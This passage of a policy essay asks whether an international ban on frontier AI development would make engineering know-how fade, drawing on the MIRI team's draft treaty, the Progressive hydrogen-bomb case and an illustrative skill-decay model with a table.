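Ending the largest training runs would do the most to make skill fade, because the unwritten know-how is concentrated there and few people have worked on them. The MIRI team estimates that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical. David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI laboratory, said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a giant computing budget. If a group that small stopped work and trained no successors, its experience could be lost within the length of a career.

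The MIRI team thinks that a much larger group, millions or tens of millions of people, has at least basic technical knowledge of AI. About 4.8 million people have taken the computer scientist Andrew Ng's online course in machine learning. A treaty could stop universities from teaching banned research, but people would still learn the basic methods. These methods need little more than calculus, statistics and programming, and ordinary software companies use them every day.

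Whether the know-how faded would also depend on how governments treated the experts. The MIRI team would have governments interview former researchers, monitor their employment, and place auditors in organisations that used to do AI research. The version on the book's website, in *Article IX*, adds monitoring of their whereabouts. As a precedent, both texts cite the International Science and Technology Center, which kept Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs after 1991. This approach makes sense for tracking what the experts are doing, but Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley found that similar schemes for biological weapons scientists had allowed whole teams to keep practising their skills. A former frontier laboratory that moved into permitted work, with auditors in the building, would be easy to watch but could also restart its old research quickly.

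Work on permitted narrow AI would probably preserve the most skill. The MIRI team's draft encourages research on medical diagnosis, drug discovery, materials, climate models and robots for specific tasks, and Scher and colleagues also mention self-driving cars. A company that trains a large driving model has to clean enormous amounts of data, keep many chips working together and decide whether a jump in the loss means the training run is in trouble. Frontier laboratories use much the same skills. Data centres that run old chatbots would also keep people skilled at finding faults in large clusters.

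Some skills would still decline. Engineers who worked only on AI for driving or proteins would get little practice at choosing training text for a general model, or at noticing when its training rewards the wrong behaviour. Narrow AI would also preserve less know-how if its training runs were small. But if Ben Cottier's estimates for copying GPT-3 apply here, engineers might learn the missing skills quickly.

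A government that wanted the know-how to fade would have to restrict narrow AI as tightly as general AI. That would sacrifice the medical and scientific benefits that these proposals are meant to preserve. Scher and colleagues try to make their research ban as narrow as possible, which probably makes it easier for governments to accept, but it also makes the know-how less likely to fade.

Chipmaking would be a better target for a ban meant to make skills fade, because much of the knowledge is unwritten and few factories do the most advanced work. Governments could close those factories, destroy their machines and disperse the teams, but the same factories also make chips for phones and other products. A hidden stock of AI chips would also give a country a much larger advantage than it would today.

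### The Progressive case

Publication is the hardest of these activities to stop, as the American government found with the hydrogen bomb. In March 1979 a federal judge barred the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how the bomb worked. Howard Morland, the freelance journalist who wrote it, had no access to classified files and had pieced it together from public sources and interviews.

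The government relied on the Atomic Energy Act, which treats information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen works it out independently. Lawyers call such information "born secret". That September, while the magazine was appealing, a newspaper in Madison printed a letter containing similar information by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer with an interest in nuclear weapons. The government dropped the case, and the magazine published Morland's article in November.

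The government's attempt to suppress the article failed because the pieces of the secret were already public, and stopping one person from assembling them did not stop others. The lawsuit made matters worse because asking a court to suppress the article suggested that much of it was right. Hansen also needed only one editor willing to print his letter.

The MIRI team cites the born-secret rule as a precedent for restricting AI research. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about the draft treaty, Scher (2025) acknowledged that the rule's legal position is still unclear. Only a district court ruled on the *Progressive* case, so other courts need not follow the decision. He and his colleagues also cite American controls on cryptography, which the government treated as a munition until 1996. That precedent is not very encouraging either, because strong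 encryption is now standard on smartphones.

However, no country is known to have built a hydrogen bomb with the help of Morland's article, and a country that tried would still have needed an atomic bomb, the materials, and years of engineering. In this respect the case supports MacKenzie and Spinardi, since publishing the explicit knowledge did not pass on the craft.

A leaked AI algorithm would be more useful to its readers, because a competent programmer could code it and test it on a small model the same day. A ban on publication could not recall the papers, code and open weights already in circulation, so at best it would limit what people could add to them. Its supporters can fairly reply that this is all they want. Yudkowsky and Soares's proposal does not depend on every researcher keeping quiet, because research would also lose its funding, its customers and most of the people who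 now do it legally.

### A worked example

Even if a ban stopped practice and teaching, the loss of skill would hold AI back only if the skill remained hard to rebuild. A simple model using only invented numbers illustrates how much this difficulty matters.

Suppose that when the ban begins, practitioners are spread evenly over a forty-year career, and that nobody replaces those who retire. After *t* years, a share 1 − *t*/40 of them is still working. Suppose also that disuse halves the skill of those who remain every ten years. The skill left, as a share of the original stock, is then

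*S*(*t*) = (1 − *t*/40) × 2^(−*t*/10)

for the first forty years. After 20 years, half the practitioners remain and each has a quarter of their old skill, so *S* is 12.5 per cent.

Let *N* be the skill needed to rebuild the models that existed before the ban, measured on the same scale. If tools and hardware stop improving, *N* stays at 1. If they keep improving so that the need halves every five years, then

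*N*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/5)

| Years after the ban | Skill left | Skill needed if tools improve | Skill left ÷ skill needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| 10 | 37.5% | 25% | 1.5 |
| 20 | 12.5% | 6.25% | 2 |
| 30 | 3.1% | 1.6% | 2 |
| 40 | 0% | 0.4% | 0 |

If tools stop improving, the country's skill after 20 years has fallen to an eighth of what rebuilding the old models takes. If tools improve at the assumed rate, the same skill is twice what rebuilding takes, so the country is better placed to build those models than when the ban began. The two effects cancel out at 20 years if the skill needed to rebuild halves about every six years and eight months.

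After about 37 years, as the last practitioners retire, the remaining skill falls below the level needed to rebuild, even with improving tools. By then, however, rebuilding takes less than 1 per cent of the original skill, which newcomers might learn fairly quickly.

The example suggests that bans on research into algorithms and chips, though proposed for other reasons, would make forgetting more effective by slowing the fall in *N*. They could not stop the fall completely, because ordinary programming tools would keep improving and people could use existing AI models to help with the work. In August 2025 the MIRI team thought that existing models did not obviously seem able to advance research much just by running. That view is harder to maintain now that Anthropic says Claude leads about a quarter of its AI research and development. If old models can do much of the engineering, a ban that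 lets people keep running them leaves *N* low from the start.

The model also leaves out the skill that stays in use in narrow AI. Suppose this is a tenth of the original skill and companies train replacements. After 20 years, about 21 per cent of the original skill remains (10 per cent plus nine-tenths of 12.5 per cent). After 40 years, 10 per cent still remains, about 26 times what is needed if tools have kept improving.

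Other omissions could change the result in either direction. AI researchers are mostly young, so they would retire later than the model assumes. Lockheed's records implied a much faster yearly loss than the 7 per cent the model attributes to disuse, but they measured efficiency, not whether anyone could still do the job. The model represents skill as a single number, so it can't show the loss of one small, essential group while everyone else remains, as happened with Fogbank. It also treats the world as one country, so it can't represent a government whose secret team keeps practising.

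### The costs of forgetting

A ban that made AI engineers forget their skills would affect safety researchers too, because they need to train and test models to find out why the models misbehave and whether a remedy works. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the restrictions once safety researchers had solved such problems for years. Researchers would probably struggle to build that record if they were losing practice, or to show that a remedy for old models would work on much stronger ones.

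Supporters of a long halt reply that researchers would otherwise have too little time. Scher and colleagues think that even a five-year pause might not be enough, and they would rather have researchers work slowly on existing models than race to make stronger ones safe. Their draft would also let safety researchers train medium-sized models with approved methods. This is a good defense of their proposal because the proposal preserves skill, but it would be less help to a government that wanted the skill to disappear.

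Inspectors have a similar problem. Under the draft treaty, they would have to distinguish permitted work from banned work, and experts on the latest AI would help to settle disputes between countries. After 20 years, few people might be able to tell whether an unfamiliar program was a harmless driving model or the start of something banned. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks the United States lost this kind of authority on biological weapons after 1969. An international agency could keep a small team practising, but the team's members would have the most valuable skills in the world, and some might leave or share what they knew. Scher points out that governments already try to stop intelligence officers and soldiers from defecting, and suggests they could do the same with AI experts.

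As with nuclear weapons, a secret programme would gain the most if everyone else lost the know-how. The MIRI team proposes making secrecy difficult by having governments track chips, interview researchers and offer asylum to whistleblowers. Governments could also call for up to 20 surprise inspections a year in each country. The team expects a determined intelligence agency to notice a large project, but concedes that a few researchers with ordinary hardware could be much harder to find.

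Scher was more candid in his talk, where he called checking the research ban one of the plan's weak points and described its methods as a "kitchen sink approach". He worried that the United States and China might each set some chips aside and assign a few of their best scientists to a hidden project.

Governments might also decide to resume AI development. Scher and colleagues imagine a single, internationally monitored project that proceeds cautiously. After a long enough halt, its staff would have read about large training runs but never managed one, and they would make beginners' mistakes with a technology that everyone had agreed was exceptionally dangerous. Supporters can reply that inexperience would also slow the project, and that it could start with small models and take as long as it needed. It could take that time only if it had no rivals. If the treaty had collapsed, several inexperienced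 teams might be racing one another, with fewer people than today who could recognise when something was going wrong.
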